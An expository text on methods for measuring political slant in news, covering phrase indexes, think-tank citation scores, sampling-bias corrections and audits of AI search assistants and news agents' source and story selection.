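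Newspapers have no known ideology to check the index against, so Gentzkow and Shapiro compared it with ratings from Mondo Times, a media directory whose users rate newspapers from liberal to conservative. The correlation was 0.40 among papers with at least two ratings and 25,000 uses of the listed phrases. It was low partly because some papers had only two raters, and because users were also judging the opinion pages, which Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to exclude from the index.

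When noise accounts for 63 percent of the variance in scores, a comparison of two individual newspapers is rarely conclusive. The noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\times 0.63}\approx 1.12$ times that of the scores. Two papers' scores would therefore have to be about 2.2 standard deviations apart to differ significantly at the usual 95 percent level. If scores follow a bell curve, only about one pair in eight is that far apart.

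Gentzkow and Shapiro could tolerate this noise because they were looking for patterns across hundreds of newspapers, where noise mostly averages out. Agent newsrooms built on the same underlying model would share the noise that comes from its style, so averaging across them would not remove it.

The analysis left out one newspaper, the Chicago Defender, which was founded for Black readers and scored more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. A large share of its hits came from one phrase, "African American", which strongly predicts liberal ideology in Congress. The same error could affect scores for specialized agent newsrooms. A startup site such as RuntimeWire might write "credit card" every day because it covers payment companies, which would shift its score toward the Democrats on the 2005 list. A researcher can catch such cases by removing the most frequent phrases one at a time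 and checking whether the score changes sharply.

Single texts are harder to score than whole newspapers. For *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, the researchers built a similar model from speeches of 2015 and 2016. It predicted members' ideology well, with a correlation of 0.85 on speeches it had not seen. On 250 segments of television news, its correlation with trained human raters was only 0.225, which means it explained about 5 percent of the variation in their ratings. Each segment was about 800 words, the length of a fairly long news story, so phrase counts from Congress are probably a poor guide to any one article by an agent. (Transformer classifiers, which take account of context, do better than phrase counts, as *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* found for newspaper articles.)

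### The estate tax example

When a rich American dies, the federal government may tax the estate. Opponents of the tax coined the name "death tax". A senior Republican staffer explained that this name "sounds like it hits everyone", whereas "estate tax" sounds like a problem for the wealthy. In Congress in 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

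Suppose these two phrases were the whole list. "Death tax" then made up $365/411=88.8$ percent of Republican mentions of the tax and $35/230=15.2$ percent of Democratic ones. To keep the numbers simple, treat each party as one speaker, with Democrats at 0 and Republicans at 1, instead of using Bush's vote share. With two phrases whose shares add up to 1, the long formula for $\hat y_n$ reduces to

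$$\hat y=\frac{s-0.152}{0.888-0.152}$$

where $s$ is the outlet's share of "death tax". The Washington Post used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax" that year, so its share was $1/14.7$, or 6.8 percent. The more conservative Washington Times used it 1.3 times as often, for a share of 43.5 percent.

| Speaker or outlet | "Death tax" as share of mentions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans in Congress | 88.8% | 1 |
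| Washington Times | 43.5% | 0.38 |
| Democrats in Congress | 15.2% | 0 |
| Washington Post | 6.8% | −0.11 |
| An agent that always writes "estate tax" | 0% | −0.21 |

The newspapers fall in the order most readers would expect, with a large gap between them. But the agent in the last row scores to the left of the average Democrat, even though it may have no political leaning on the subject. "Estate tax" is the ordinary legal name, so a charter that required agents to call every tax by its legal name would produce this score, as would an underlying model that had picked up a formal style in post-training. Democrats score to the right of the agent only because they sometimes said "death tax", perhaps to complain about the term.

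The Washington Times also scores closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans on this pair. This may be because using official names is a convention of news writing, which reporters tend to follow whatever their politics. If so, the midpoint between the parties is a poor benchmark for neutral news, at least on this tax. The gap of 0.50 between the two newspapers is more informative, because any convention they share cancels out.

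Formality can also push a score to the right. "Global war on terrorism" was an official name too, and in the 2005 Record it was strongly Republican. An agent that stuck to official names would use some Democratic phrases and some Republican ones, and its score would depend on which party had happened to adopt more of the official vocabulary that year. In the formula, the agent's style would be related to the slopes $b_p$, and the estimate fails when that is true.

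If the staffer was right, readers who only ever see "estate tax" will think of it as a tax on the rich, whether the writer was partisan or just formal. The agent's wording could therefore be called slanted whatever the cause. But the effect on readers doesn't identify the cause, which an operator would need to know to decide whether to correct the tilt by changing the style rules or the model. It is also unclear what a less slanted agent would write. Using "death tax" in 15 percent of mentions would bring the score to 0, but it wouldn't improve the reporting.

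Small counts add sampling error. Suppose an agent newsroom chooses its words as the Washington Times does but mentions the tax only 20 times in a year. Its score of 0.38 would have a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.30, and reducing that to ±0.05 would take roughly 700 mentions. The full index reduces this error considerably because it counts 1,000 phrases. The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample used those phrases more than 13,000 times in 2005, and papers in the bottom quarter by circulation averaged over 4,000 uses. An AI-written local paper that mostly covers zoning and school boards may use them far less often.

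### Why small samples exaggerate differences

Researchers will often want to measure how differently two groups write without comparing either group to Congress. They might compare an agent newsroom with the local newspapers in its area, or one outlet's articles before and after a change of model. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) showed in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices* that standard methods can find large differences where there are none.

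They measured how easily a listener could guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Let $q^R_j$ be the probability that a phrase spoken by a Republican is phrase $j$, and $q^D_j$ the same for a Democrat. A listener who starts out with no idea of the party and hears phrase $j$ should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

$$\rho_j=\frac{q^R_j}{q^R_j+q^D_j}$$

Partisanship is the probability that the listener assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

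$$\pi=\frac12\sum_j q^R_j\,\rho_j+\frac12\sum_j q^D_j\,(1-\rho_j)$$

A $\pi$ of 0.5 means that the phrases don't help identify the speaker's party, and 1 means that they always reveal it. If the two names for the estate tax were the only phrases, $\pi$ would be 0.77.

The true probabilities are unknown, and using the observed frequencies in their place gives a very inaccurate estimate when the vocabulary is large. Suppose two parties speak in exactly the same way, so that $\pi$ is really 0.5, and the sample contains 1,000 phrases, each spoken twice. By chance, about 250 of them will come from Republicans both times and 250 from Democrats both times. Those 500 phrases will look like perfect party markers, and the estimate will be about 0.75. More text would reduce the error, because a phrase used hundreds of times is unlikely to be one-sided by chance.

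Even Congress did not produce enough text for the shortcut to work. Gentzkow and colleagues had 287 million uses of 508,352 phrases, from speeches given between 1873 and 2016. The shortcut suggested that political language had been much more partisan in the past than it is now. To test this, they assigned speakers to parties at random, which makes the true value 0.5 in every period. The estimates were still far from 0.5, and they rose and fell over the decades much as the estimates based on speakers' actual parties did. Most of the apparent change over time was sampling error that varied with how much members talked. Keeping only the most common 1 percent of phrases did not remove the error.

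The simpler of their two corrections leaves out the speaker under examination. To judge how partisan speaker $i$'s phrases are, it uses values of $\rho$ computed from everyone else:

$$\hat\pi^{\text{LO}}=\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\hat q_i\cdot\hat\rho_{-i}+\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\hat q_i\cdot(1-\hat\rho_{-i})$$

Here $R$ and $D$ are the sets of Republican and Democratic speakers, $\hat q_i$ lists speaker $i$'s phrase frequencies, and the dot means multiplying two lists phrase by phrase and adding the results. In the example with 1,000 phrases, suppose two different people spoke each phrase. Once one speaker is set aside, the other is equally likely to belong to either party, so lucky and unlucky guesses cancel and the estimate averages 0.5.

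Their preferred correction fits a statistical model in which each phrase has its own party effect, and it adds a penalty for every effect that is not zero. A party effect for a phrase that only two Republicans ever used would improve the model's fit by less than the penalty, so it stays at zero, whereas the effect for "death tax" improves the fit by more. The model also controls for a speaker's state, gender and chamber, and for whether the speaker's party held the majority, so that regional expressions, for example, are not mistaken for partisan ones.

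Both corrections reversed the historical picture. After hearing one minute of speech, a listener would, on average, have assigned a 54 percent chance to the speaker's actual party in the 1870s and only 57 percent around 1990. By 2007 to 2009, the average was 73 percent. Most of the increase came from how the parties talked about the same topics, and little came from which topics they chose.

The error makes small outlets look unusual, but it does not favor either party. If two agent newsrooms write identically, and one has published 200 articles and the other 20,000, the smaller one will seem to differ more from any newspaper. Leaving out all coverage of an event at once avoids this problem. Leaving out one article at a time would probably not be enough, because the outlet's other articles on the same event would share its phrases. Shuffling the outlet labels, again keeping each event's coverage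 together, then shows how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Applying the method to AI text

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), published by the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, presents what Rozado believes is the first comparison of AI text with congressional language. Rozado used a chi-squared test to pick 1,000 Democratic and 1,000 Republican two-word phrases from speeches given between 2010 and 2022, and used a sample of New York Times articles to remove phrases that nobody uses outside Congress. The remaining Democratic phrases include "gun violence" and "minimum wage", and the Republican ones include "illegal immigrants" and "government spending".

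Rozado tested 20 chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 short commentaries on each of 290 public figures, for a total of 5,160 texts per model. Six base models, which have been through pretraining but not post-training, did the same, as did LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, two models that Rozado had trained to be partisan.

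Instead of solving for an ideology, Rozado measured which party's use of the 2,000 phrases each model's use resembled more. The measure of distance was the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of frequencies $P$ and $Q$ with average $M=(P+Q)/2$, it is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_j P_j\log\frac{P_j}{M_j}+\frac12\sum_j Q_j\log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}$$

The distance between $P$ and $Q$ is zero when they are identical and grows as they become more different. A model's score is its distance from the Democrats minus its distance from the Republicans, so a negative score means its wording is closer to the Democrats'.

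All 20 chat models had negative scores. The base models leaned the same way but much less, so post-training may add to the tilt. Rozado cautions that base models often write incoherently, which could hide a tilt that was already there. Two other distance measures gave similar results.

The scores of the two partisan models suggest that zero may not indicate neutral wording. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, but RightwingGPT leaned only slightly Republican, although Rozado had trained it on right-wing material. One explanation is that LeftwingGPT is more extreme. Another, which Rozado suggests, is that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" and "domestic violence" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget" and "fiscal year". If so, ordinary writing would score below zero, which would explain some of the tilt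 in the 20 chat models. Rozado calls this idea speculative because it is hard to establish what everyday language is.

Rozado checked the method on a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. The scores correlated at 0.80 with ratings by AllSides, a company that rates outlets from left to right. This is good evidence that the method can rank outlets when it has a year of articles from each, but not that zero is in the right place, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. Comparing the models' scores with those of outlets that AllSides rates as center would have given a more useful reference point.

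Using the New York Times as a filter could also remove some of the most distinctive phrases from the Republican list, if the newspaper avoids them as the Washington Post mostly avoided "death tax". It is unclear how often this happened. Using several newspapers with different political leanings would reduce the risk.

The study is also limited as evidence about news agents because none of the texts were news. One prompt asked the model to discuss how the United States could refine its policies on a topic. This invites proposals for government action, and perhaps also the vocabulary of the party that proposes more government action. A model reporting on a budget vote has facts, names and quotations to work with, which leave less room for its own vocabulary. The models are also from 2024 and earlier, so their scores are out of date, even if the method is still current.

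### What has to change for agents

**The reference texts must be recent**, because the party that uses a phrase more can change. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that in 2007 and 2008, Democrats said "American people" more often than Republicans did, 278 times per 100,000 phrases against 230. In 2015 and 2016, Republicans said it more, 327 times against 205. An agent that uses the phrase often would look more Democratic when scored against the older texts and more Republican when scored against the newer ones. "Minimum wage" also changed, from a Republican phrase in the late 1980s to a Democratic one by 2005.

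An updated list has problems too. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, rebuilt the index from the 2021 Congressional Record. Their Democratic phrases include "American rescue plan" and "low vaccination rates", and their Republican phrases include "Afghan security forces" and "high gas prices". Many of these phrases are tied to events of that year and will rarely appear in 2026 news. "Federal income tax" is on both parties' lists. Anyone tracking an agent over several years should score all the articles with one fixed list, then again with a newer one. If a trend appears with only one list, it probably comes from the choice of list rather than a change in the agent.

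Wang and colleagues used their index on 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. At least half scored exactly zero, which is unsurprising because the average comment had about 34 words and short comments rarely contain a phrase like "corporate tax rate". The index's agreement with seven trained classifiers was positive but tiny, and even the closest classifier accounted for only 0.1 percent of the variation in scores. Headlines and social media posts by agents are just as short. For these, it is better to add up the phrase counts over thousands of texts and compute one score than to score each text and take an average, because a headline with a single listed phrase would get an extreme score from just two words.

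Quotations need separate treatment. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked seven of their phrases by hand and found that 10 percent of the hits were inside quotation marks, rising to 36 percent for "death tax". Suppose an agent writes "estate tax" once in its own voice and quotes a senator who says "death tax" twice. On the simplified scale, the whole article scores 0.70, close to the average Republican, while the agent's own words score −0.21. The second score measures the agent's own wording, and the difference between the two comes from whom it chose to quote. A researcher should report both, because an agent could write in neutral language and let one party's politicians supply all the loaded terms.

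Removing quoted text does not remove every borrowed phrase. An agent paraphrasing a press release may write "the senator wants to repeal the death tax," which repeats the senator's term without quoting it. Phrase counts also ignore context, so each use of "death tax" counts as Republican, even in an article explaining why the tax's opponents call it that.

**Copied text is harder to find than it used to be.** Gentzkow and Shapiro wanted to score each newspaper's own news stories, so their searches excluded editorials, letters and stories credited to the Associated Press. This worked fairly well. In their check, about 71 percent of hits came from the newspaper's own news stories, 3 percent from wire stories, and 22 percent from pieces that were or might be opinion. For "death tax", opinion made up about half of the hits.

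Copied text is rarely that easy to identify. An agent that rewrites a wire story may publish it under an invented byline, with half of the sentences changed. Searching for credits will miss this, so the researcher has to compare each article with the pages the agent read and set aside long runs of matching words. The remaining text is closer to the agent's own wording. The copied text matters just as much to readers, so it belongs in any score of the published stream, but it needs careful counting. If 45 local papers carry versions of one wire story, that story's phrases will enter the total 45 times, and the papers will seem to agree with one another far more than their own writing justifies.

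The formula for $\hat y_n$ also works in countries with several parties, because $y_c$ can be any number that places a speaker on a scale. For an Italian deputy, it could be experts' left-right rating of the deputy's party. If one dimension is too crude, each phrase can have one slope for economic policy and another for social policy, which gives the outlet two scores. Only the chi-squared step assumes two parties, and a researcher could instead choose the phrases whose use varies most across all parties.

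Interpreting the scale is harder. When a coalition governs, its members defend the budget and everyone else attacks it, so phrases may separate government from opposition more sharply than left from right. An agent that relied on ministry press releases would then look right-wing under a right-wing government and left-wing under a left-wing one, with no change in its habits. Gentzkow and colleagues allowed for majority status in their model, and a European version would need to do the same, preferably with speeches from before and after a change of government. It would also need their random-label test. They point to a British study whose measure showed party differences even in simulated data where party had no effect on speech.

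## Measuring which sources and stories an agent selects

Phrase counts miss slant that comes from whom an outlet cites and which stories it runs. To measure that slant, a researcher has to count the citations and stories and compare the counts with some reference.

Economists and political scientists developed these methods for newspapers and television. The evidence about AI comes from experiments in which models choose between articles, from search assistants, and from agents that researchers built to do journalism tasks, but none of it comes from a working agent newsroom.

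### Scoring an outlet by the groups it cites

Groseclose and Milyo (2005), in *A Measure of Media Bias*, scored 20 American news outlets by the think tanks and advocacy groups they cited. A reporter who needs a quote about taxes can call the conservative Heritage Foundation or the liberal Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Members of Congress make a similar choice when they quote a group in a speech, and their votes show their politics. If a newspaper cites one group twice as often as another, it gets the score of the kind of member who cites them in the same 2:1 ratio. This way, nobody has to decide whether a given think tank is liberal, which people disagree about in several cases.

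The scale comes from Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal organization that rates members of Congress on their votes. Higher scores are more liberal. Research assistants searched the Congressional Record from 1993 to 2002 for citations of 200 groups, then did the same for each outlet's news stories, leaving out editorials. Supporters of Al Gore did about half of the coding, and supporters of George W. Bush did the other half.

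The count excluded citations that criticized a group or gave it a political label, as in "even the conservative Heritage Foundation". Groseclose and Milyo wanted only cases in which the speaker treated the group as a disinterested expert. The New York Times, for example, labeled conservative groups more often than liberal ones, so including the labeled citations would have moved its score 3.8 points to the right.

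The statistical model treats each citation as a choice. A member of Congress with ADA score $x_i$ gets some benefit from citing group $j$:

$$a_j + b_j x_i + e_{ij}$$

Here $a_j$ is the group's appeal to everyone, such as a reputation for good research. The slope $b_j$ is how much its appeal grows as the speaker becomes more liberal, and $e_{ij}$ covers everything else that affects the choice. Under a standard assumption about how $e_{ij}$ varies, the probability that the member picks group $j$ is

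$$P(i \text{ cites } j)=\frac{\exp(a_j+b_j x_i)}{\sum_k \exp(a_k+b_k x_i)}$$

The formula for a news outlet is the same, except that an unknown score $c_m$ replaces $x_i$. A computer then searches for the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make all the observed citations in Congress and the news most probable.

For any two groups, the sum in the denominator cancels, so the ratio of their citations depends only on the differences between their $a$ and $b$ values. The estimated slope was 0.038 for the Brookings Institution and 0.026 for the American Enterprise Institute. The ratio of Brookings citations to American Enterprise Institute citations should therefore be $\exp(0.012\times 60)\approx 2.05$ times as high for a member with a score of 80 as for a member with a score of 20.

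A small change in behavior corresponds to a large political distance. With only these two groups, a 10 percent rise in an outlet's ratio would move its score by $\ln(1.1)/0.012\approx 8$ points. Groseclose and Milyo got steadier estimates by using 44 individual groups and pooling the rest into six.

"A Measure of Media Bias" puts the political center at 50.1, the average score for Congress from 1995 to 1999, adjusted for the overrepresentation of small states and the lack of voting members from Washington, D.C. Eighteen of the 20 outlets scored to the left of that center. The exceptions were the Washington Times and Fox News' *Special Report*. The New York Times scored close to Joe Lieberman, a Democratic senator with a score of 74.2, and NPR's *Morning Edition* scored 66.3. The Wall Street Journal, scored only on its news pages, was the most liberal outlet. But all the outlets except one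 fell between the average Democrat and the average Republican in Congress.

### Whether reporters and politicians cite for the same reasons

The model gives each group a single $a_j$ for both Congress and the press, so it assumes that, apart from ideology, reporters and politicians find the same groups useful for the same reasons. In *Does the US Media Have a Liberal Bias?*, Nyhan (2012) argues that their reasons differ. Reporters often need someone who understands a technical subject, whereas politicians usually want support for a position. If more of the recognized experts work at groups on the left or in the center, reporters will cite those groups more than Congress does, and the model will count the difference as liberal slant.

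Groseclose and Milyo's own counts give this argument some support:

| Group | Average score of members citing it | Citations in Congress | Citations in the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heritage Foundation | 20.0 | 369 | 288 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies | 46.3 | 79 | 432 |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | 51.9 | 26 | 328 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 60.2 | 45 | 403 |

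The news outlets cited the three foreign policy institutes 1,163 times, while members of Congress cited them 150 times. Two of the three are close to the center of the scale, so liberal reporters probably don't explain the gap. News organizations probably cover foreign affairs more than Congress discusses them. But every citation that goes to one of these institutes instead of Heritage moves an outlet's score to the left.

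Nyhan has two further objections. Heritage works hard to persuade legislators, and if it succeeds, Congress will cite it more and the press will look more liberal by comparison. The congressional and press data also cover different periods. Several newspapers' scores are based on less than a year of articles, mostly from after September 11, 2001, when a typical story might have quoted a Bush administration official and then Amnesty International for balance. Only the Amnesty quote would count, because the administration is not a think tank.

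Groseclose and Milyo anticipated the objection about expertise. They pointed out that it holds only if journalists care more about quality than legislators do and the liberal groups are better. If only one of these is true, the error runs the other way. They also added three rough indicators of scholarship to the model: whether a group is closed to public membership, whether its staff have titles such as "fellow", and whether its offices are away from K Street, where Washington's lobbyists cluster. This changed the average score by less than three points. Nyhan replies that these indicators put the Family Research Council, a conservative advocacy group, in the same category as RAND. His criticism is fair, because an indicator that doesn't separate those two groups can do little to correct for expertise.

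The result also depends heavily on one group. The political scientist John Gasper repeated the analysis without the National Taxpayers Union, the group that Congress cited most. According to Good Authority, a political science site, the outlets' scores fell by nearly nine points on average. The 20 outlets had averaged about 62.6, or 12.5 points to the left of center, so the group accounts for roughly 70 percent of the gap. According to a VoxEU column, the liberal bias essentially disappears without the group.

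A single politician can shift a source's score. Members of Congress who cited the American Civil Liberties Union had an average score of 49.8, which makes the group look centrist. The average is that low because conservatives liked to quote the group's opposition to a campaign finance bill. Senator Mitch McConnell alone supplied more than an eighth of the citations, and without him the average is 55.9.

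In a later book, Groseclose defended the scores by arguing that they agree with Gentzkow and Shapiro's phrase-based scores. Only six outlets appear in both studies, which is too few to show whether the two sets of scores agree. Nyhan found a correlation of 0.36 among the six, which rises to 0.94 if only the Wall Street Journal is left out and falls to −0.90 if only the Washington Times is left out.

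These problems make Congress a poor reference for agents, though citations can still be useful for studying them. An agent cannot phone an expert, so it will tend to cite groups that publish readable reports on the open web, whatever their politics. Comparing the agent with human reporters covering the same events removes part of the problem, because both are writing news. The researcher should also drop each group from the analysis in turn and check whether the result holds.

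Two complications are specific to agents. When an agent rewrites a newspaper article, its citations come from the newspaper, so the researcher has to check which ones the agent added or cut. An AI-written local paper may also go months without mentioning a national think tank. In that case it would make more sense to count citations of police unions, tenants' groups and business associations, and to use council members' own citations to place those groups on a scale.

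### Airtime and quoted words

Citation counts treat a five-word quote and a long interview alike. Kim, Lelkes and McCrain (2022), in *Measuring Dynamic Media Bias*, took account of length. They used face recognition data to find out who appeared on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC between 2010 and 2020, and estimated each person's ideology from campaign donations. A channel's score is the average ideology of the people on screen, weighted by their time there:

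$$S=\frac{\sum_p t_p\,x_p}{\sum_p t_p}$$

where $t_p$ is person $p$'s screen time and $x_p$ is that person's ideology. The calculation works for a single program or a single month, so it can show when a channel changed. The gap between Fox News and the other two channels widened after the 2016 election.

For a text agent, $t_p$ can be the number of words quoted. If an article quotes 90 words from a senator with an ideology score of +0.6 and 30 words from one with a score of −0.4, the weighted average is $(54-12)/120=+0.35$. Counting each senator once would give only +0.10 and ignore that the first got three times as much space. The formula applies directly to the videos and podcasts that RuntimeWire makes from its articles.

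A score based on airtime doesn't distinguish approval from criticism, so a program that plays a long clip of a politician to mock him moves its score toward his politics. Groseclose and Milyo had people remove critical citations by hand, which is impractical for years of television but feasible for a few thousand articles. Officeholders also get attention because of their jobs, so a change of president will shift every outlet's score. Comparing outlets over the same days avoids this problem.

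### Which outlets search assistants choose

A web search assistant has to choose news outlets to draw on, as an agent newsroom does before it writes. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) classified the outlets cited by three companies' search models by political leaning. Left-leaning outlets received 14.5 percent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and right-leaning outlets received 0.3 percent. The figures were 26.3 and 0.8 percent for Google's models, and 23.6 and 1.2 percent for Perplexity's.

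These numbers are lopsided, but they do not show how much the models themselves contributed to the imbalance. Even a model with no preference would rarely cite right-leaning outlets if they published little on the questions asked or blocked AI companies from reading their sites. The task also affects which sources a model cites. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) examined GPT models with web search and found that they tended to cite left-leaning, highly credible sources. The most cited was PolitiFact, a fact-checking site and therefore a natural source for this task.

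Comparing an agent's selection with another news service's on the same day can help measure slant. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, every evening for a week in May 2025. They also collected Google News results for the same topics and used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a media-rating site, to identify each outlet's political leaning.

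GPT-4o-Mini and Claude showed more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini leaned slightly further left. These results are compatible with the citation figures above, which don't use Google News as a baseline. Minici and colleagues cite an earlier audit that found a left-leaning bias in Google's selection of news, so an assistant can cite many more left-leaning outlets than right-leaning ones and still be to the right of Google News. All three assistants gave less prominence to the New York Times and the Guardian than Google News did, which may explain some of the shift.

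The assistants also drew on fewer outlets than Google News, which showed about 20 per topic. Gemini showed 15, Claude 13 and GPT-4o-Mini 11, although the difference for Gemini was not statistically significant. With fewer outlets, a single prominent one has more influence on the average. Commercial ties may explain the prominence of some outlets. GPT-4o-Mini gave more space and higher positions than the other systems did to 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships.

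Claude more often turned to official and advocacy sites, such as whitehouse.gov and the American Civil Liberties Union's. Outlet ratings work poorly for these sites. The reported statistics imply that about one in six results had no political rating, and government websites were probably among them. But a White House press release is hardly neutral, and an agent that replaced newspapers with press releases could look less slanted only because its sources were no longer counted.

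The results were fairly stable. Describing the user as rich or poor, young or old, or left- or right-wing did not significantly change which outlets appeared. When the researchers repeated the same queries to GPT-4o-Mini and compared two lists of links, typically 80 percent of the links found in either list were in both. The models are now old, so the direction of each one's lean is mostly of historical interest, but an operator could repeat the audit on a current agent in a week.

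### Separating an outlet's name from its articles

When a model picks an article from search results, researchers cannot tell whether it did so for the content or for the outlet's name, because the two always appear together. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) separated them in experiments on 12 models from six providers. Most were small models with downloadable weights, and two were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano.

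One experiment used pairs of AI-written articles that reported the same story in different words. The researchers labeled the articles in each pair with the names of two outlets, drawn from lists of 20 left-leaning, 20 centrist and 20 right-leaning outlets, and asked the model which article it would publish. They controlled for the order of the articles. If the names had no effect, the model would choose each outlet about half the time. The rate at which GPT-4.1-Mini chose each outlet had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points across outlets.

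When the researchers showed only the outlets' names and asked which had higher journalistic standards, the standard deviation rose to 29 points. That is about what a model would produce if it ranked all 60 outlets and always followed the ranking. So the model had something close to a strict ranking, which it applied more loosely when it had articles to read. Agreement between stated and actual preferences varied widely across models, so an operator can't find out which sources an agent favors just by asking it.

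The form of the name also made a difference. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80 percent of the time under its full name, but only 53 percent under its X handle. Agents such as RuntimeWire's, which read many posts on X, may treat the same organization differently depending on where they find it. The researchers also warn that an impostor could exploit a model's preference for a respected outlet by using a similar name.

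The larger experiment used real news. AllSides collects coverage of the same event from the left, center and right. For 3,855 events, each model received one article from each side and had to choose the one that best met journalistic standards. The researchers balanced the order of the articles and ran six versions:

| Version | What the model saw |
|---|---|
| Source hidden | Titles and text, without outlet names |
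| Source shown | Titles, text and the correct outlet names |
| Do not be biased | The same, plus an instruction to ignore preconceptions about outlets and judge the article |
| Three swaps | Titles and text with outlet names exchanged, for example between left and right |

Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets by name. They already tended to pass over right-leaning articles, and showing the outlet names strengthened that tendency. They would choose a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Smaller models chose more evenly. Instructing the models not to be biased had little effect, and in some cases the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles grew.

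Swapping the source names lets us estimate the effects of text and name separately. Consider only the left- and right-leaning articles, and let $\alpha$ be the effect of right-leaning text and $\beta$ the effect of a right-leaning name on the log odds of choosing the article with right-leaning text. These log odds are $\alpha+\beta$ with correct names and $\alpha-\beta$ with swapped names, so half their sum is $\alpha$ and half their difference is $\beta$.

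As an invented example, suppose a model chooses the right-leaning article 23 percent of the time with correct source names and 69 percent with swapped names. The log odds are −1.2 and +0.8, so $\alpha=-0.2$ and $\beta=-1.0$. The name matters five times as much as the text, and the model should choose the right-leaning article 45 percent of the time when names are hidden. If the measured rate with hidden names is very different, the effects of name and text are not additive, and the researcher needs a more complicated statistical model.

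A model's preference for certain outlet names may reflect reliability rather than politics. The prompt asked about journalistic standards, and the left-leaning list included the Associated Press, while the right-leaning one included Breitbart and the Epoch Times. A model that selected only for reliability could favor the left-leaning list if its outlets were more reliable on average. Nyhan raised a similar objection about the expertise of think tanks. Khan and colleagues take no position on whether the preferences are desirable. Comparing left- and right-leaning outlets with the same reliability rating would help separate the two explanations, though the rating may itself be slanted.

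An operator's charter instruction to treat all outlets equally may not work. Removing outlet names before the selection step would be more dependable, but it would also deprive the agent of useful information, since a name is often the quickest way to recognize a hoax site. These experiments do not show where the preferences come from.

To run the swap test on a working agent, the researcher has to change the outlet's name everywhere it appears in a saved copy of the feed. The name is usually in the web address and may also be in the text ("a spokesman told the Post"). The articles should also be newer than the model's training data, or the model may recognize them even without the outlet's name. Khan and colleagues released the program that collects AllSides articles, so others can repeat the test on new ones.

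### Which stories get covered

Story choice is harder to measure than source choice because newspapers do not publish lists of what they left out. Groseclose and Milyo thought it would be very difficult to identify all the stories journalists choose from. Two later studies of news produced by people found ways to deal with this problem, and both methods adapt well to agents, whose software can record every story they reject.

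Larcinese, Puglisi and Snyder (2011), in *Partisan Bias in Economic News*, used official statistics. The government publishes an unemployment rate every month whether or not a newspaper writes about it. The researchers measured how much coverage American newspapers gave to unemployment, inflation, the federal budget and the trade deficit from 1996 to 2005, a period with one Democratic and one Republican president. Then they asked whether newspapers that usually endorsed Democrats treated bad figures differently depending on who was president. In simplified form:

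$$\text{coverage}_{nt}=\beta\,(u_t\times R_t\times D_n)+\text{other terms}$$

Here $u_t$ is the unemployment rate in month $t$, $R_t$ is 1 under a Republican president and 0 otherwise, and $D_n$ measures how often newspaper $n$ endorses Democrats. The other terms allow for each newspaper's usual level of coverage and for the separate effects of the three variables. A positive $\beta$ means that Democratic-leaning newspapers give extra coverage to high unemployment under a Republican president. The researchers found this pattern for unemployment, but it was less robust for the trade deficit and absent for inflation.

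Agent newsrooms are too new for a comparison between presidents. But state unemployment figures also come out every month, and both parties have governors. For each state jobs report that reaches an agent, its log should show whether the report passed the selection step. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Share of reports selected | Republican governor | Democratic governor |
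|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rose | 6% | 4% |
| Unemployment fell | 3% | 4% |

This agent selects 6% of reports that are bad for a Republican governor and 3% of those that aren't. For Democratic governors, it selects 4% in both cases. The tilt is therefore $(6-3)-(4-4)=3$ percentage points. States with Republican governors differ from the others in size and region, which could affect how newsworthy their figures seem. Rerunning the agent on saved reports with the governors' parties swapped would show whether party was the reason.

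A log of the stories in an agent's feed is needed to tell whether the selection step caused an imbalance in what the agent published. Suppose 60 percent of the scandals on a site involve Republicans. If 60 percent of the scandals in the agent's feed also did, the selection step was even-handed, and any tilt came from the list of sources or from events themselves. If the feed was evenly split, the selection step produced the imbalance. The published articles are the same in both cases.

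Detecting small differences in selection rates requires long logs. A test needs about 3,800 candidate stories on each side to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 3 percent selection rate from a 2 percent one at the usual 5 percent significance level. It needs more if many of the stories cover the same events. RuntimeWire mostly covers startups and AI, so a test limited to party politics could take a long time there, even though its agents go through thousands of stories a week.

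An experiment can get an answer sooner. For *There Is No Liberal Media Bias...*, Hassell, Holbein and Miles (2020) emailed thousands of American political journalists to ask whether they would be interested in covering a state legislative candidate's campaign. The email described the candidate's ideology, which the researchers varied at random. Journalists showed about as much interest in conservatives as in progressives, although far more of them identified as Democrats than as Republicans.

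That is good evidence against one kind of selection bias, and a reason not to infer an outlet's slant from its staff's opinions. But it covers only the first step, because a journalist who replies to an email may never write the story, or may write a hostile one.

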